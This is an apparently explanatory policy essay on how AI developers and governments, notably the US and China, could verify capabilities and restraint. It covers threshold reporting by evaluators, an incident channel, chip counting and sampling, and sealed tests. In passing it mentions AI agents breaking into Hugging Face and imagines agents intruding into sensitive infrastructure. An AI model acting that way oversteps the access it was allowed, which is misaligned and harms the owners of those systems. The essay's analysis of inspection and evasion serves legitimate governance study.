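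Evaluators could help competing companies without telling them everything. Suppose two companies let the same evaluator test all their models, including internal ones, every month. The evaluator scores their best models at 52 and 55, but announces only whether each company is above an agreed limit of 60. Each company learns that the other is keeping to the limit, but not that their scores are close. Knowing that could make a highly decisive race more reckless. If one company later crosses the limit, the other should hear within about a month instead of waiting for a release.

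A single limit has disadvantages. When the first company is announced to have crossed 60, its rival learns that it is behind, and everyone learns that 60 is achievable. The evaluator also has to measure accurately enough to distinguish 58 from 62, which METR's experience with recent models suggests may be difficult.

The safety audits in the White House accord could improve the companies' procedures without telling a rival much about their models.

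Evaluators would reassure a rival state only if it trusted them. Beijing has little reason to trust an American nonprofit whose published findings an American company can redact. It would have more confidence in a team that included Chinese experts, but American companies would worry that those experts would take what they learned back to their own laboratories.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue about AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. China's foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House used the term "super intelligence". The two leaders were due to discuss the idea further at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen on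 18 and 19 November.

The incident channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it hadn't ordered the intrusion. A direct channel would at least let the two governments talk before retaliating.

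A message calling an attack an accident proves little by itself, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The message would be more believable if the sender handed over records of what the agents had done and helped to shut them down. The sender may also learn the truth too late. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, Washington might have spent a week sincerely denying that American AI was responsible, and the denial would have looked like a lie once the truth came out.

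The two countries also need to agree on what to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer in each country. The answers would determine whether the channel covers the cases most likely to cause a crisis. Even if the definition included theft, a government would be unlikely to report that its own spies had stolen a model.

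The dialogue has wider aims than the channel. Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that the talks also aim to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in control. If both countries used the same tests, each could interpret the other's published scores more easily, but the tests wouldn't reveal whether the other had a stronger model that it hadn't tested publicly.

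Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told reporters that Trump felt freer to approve the talks because he believed America was ahead. If Chan is right, accurate evidence that China was catching up might make Washington less willing to talk. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Checking chips instead of promises

Inspectors could check computing power without seeing how a developer builds its models. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor and halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher leave open how governments would monitor known chips and how much computing power governments would need to watch after a halt.

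The simplest check would be to count chips. Inspectors who knew how many chips a country had could estimate the most training it could do in a given period. At the speed assumed earlier, a country with 100,000 chips needs about a month for 10^26 operations, while one with 10,000 needs more than nine months. Satellites can find large data centres, so a country would struggle to hide all of its chips, though it might hide a small share.

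Inspectors would also want to know what the chips were doing. Suppose each chip kept a tamper-proof record of its work, and a developer secretly used 5% of its chips for a banned project. Inspectors who read the records of 59 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one used for the project. If the developer used only 1% of its chips, they would need to check 299 for the same chance. These numbers barely depend on the size of the data centre, so inspections could be fairly cheap. But a random sample can't include chips that the developer hasn't declared.

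Even an exact count of training operations would not reveal a model's capability level. A developer that doubles the efficiency of its training can get as much from 10^26 operations as it used to get from twice that number. Better software around a model can also make it more capable without further training. OpenAI's scores in puzzle games show how large this effect can be.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why technologies with both civil and military uses can be hard to inspect. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need close access to find violations. If the technology is also common throughout a country's economy and armed forces, that access exposes other secrets. Technologies with both features fall into what they call a "dead zone", where states find it hard to agree on inspections thorough enough to work but not so thorough that they amount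 to spying.

An AI model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair them or an army exploit them, and the chips look the same either way. To tell the difference, an inspector might have to read the model's instructions and outputs, which would expose the bank's weaknesses or the army's targets. Counting chips avoids much of this problem because it reveals less, but that also means it can't show what a model is for.

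### Showing what a model can do without showing how

A developer could prove a model's capability level in a sealed test. It would run the model on a computer with no outside connection. A rival would supply tasks the developer hadn't seen, so the developer couldn't prepare the model for them. Software both sides had inspected would grade the answers. Only the final score would leave the room, so the rival would never see the weights or the training method. The developer could publish a hash of the weights beforehand to let inspectors check later whether it had used the same model elsewhere.

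An outside test, like other tests, would establish only a minimum for what the developer could do, since the developer might have a stronger model in another building. The testers might need the developer's own supporting software to draw out a model's full ability, and that software is part of the method the developer wants to protect. A hacking test would also show the developer which kinds of targets worried its rival.

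Sealed tests are therefore better for proving a country's strength than its restraint. To verify restraint, inspectors would also have to check chips, so that a developer couldn't easily train a second model in secret. Neither check needs to be perfect. If chip inspections have a 70% chance of exposing a hidden project and an inside evaluator independently has a 50% chance, the project would escape both only 15% of the time.

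Inspection might also make Barnett and Scher's "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, which resembles MAIM, less fragile. They think it stays stable only if states can see a good deal of each other's AI projects and remain able to sabotage them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get through. Agreed inspections could let states see some of what they need to without making models easier to steal. But inspections would not preserve a rival's ability to sabotage a project, so developers and their governments would still have to decide how much protection to give up.

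### What disclosure costs

A developer that discloses only how capable its model is still shows competitors what is possible, and they may be able to guess part of the method from the kinds of task where the model improved most. A monthly statement that a company is below a limit reveals far less than a table of scores.

Disclosure can also guide spies. A government that learns which of a dozen American laboratories has the strongest internal model knows which one to hack. An inspector's visit could show a saboteur which parts of a data centre are hardest to replace. Disclosing capabilities without locations reduces this danger, but a company's main sites are often public knowledge.

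Disclosure rules can also encourage secrecy. Because the state laws require a public report only when a developer deploys a model, a company that doesn't want to publish one has a reason to keep its model in-house for longer. This incentive is probably weak today, since leading developers already publish system cards, which satisfy the requirement. It would be stronger if regulators began to demand evidence that competitors could use. Requiring public reports on internal models would remove this incentive, but some developers might respond by moving research to a country with looser rules.

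The laws' thresholds leave gaps too. A small company with an unusually efficient method could build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's law counts all the computing power used to train and modify a model, but if that model learned from a stronger one, the definition doesn't mention the power used to train the stronger model. A company that distilled a competitor's model might therefore stay below the threshold. Legislators could correct this, since the California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

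### Should developers disclose selectively?

The case for selective disclosure is that different audiences need different information. A competitor in a joint slowdown needs to know that a company is keeping to the agreed limit, while an evaluator needs the evidence behind that claim. An allied government might need details of a software flaw to protect its hospitals. Giving each audience only the information it needs would spare it from guessing, without publishing details that would help thieves and imitators.

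Opponents can reply that a developer free to choose what it reveals will reveal what suits it. It might share worrying results with a friendly government and reassuring ones with the public, or let one competitor test its model but not another. A rival that knows this will treat even accurate disclosures as advertising, and may be most suspicious of what the developer shares with others.

A developer could answer much of this objection by setting the terms of disclosure in advance. It could promise that an evaluator will report on the same question on the first day of every month, whatever the answer. The developer then couldn't time its disclosures to impress investors or alarm a competitor. Regular reports would be particularly useful for internal models, which have no release date to prompt an announcement.

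Such a promise would also be hard to abandon quietly. If a company reported six times that it was below the limit and then stopped, rivals would take its silence as a sign that it had crossed. A developer that wanted to keep its future capabilities ambiguous would therefore have a reason never to start reporting. A law could overcome this reluctance by making every large developer report, although California, New York and Illinois don't yet require public reports of this kind. No authority could impose the same duty on the United States and China, so each government would have to decide that seeing the other's reports was worth giving up its own ambiguity.
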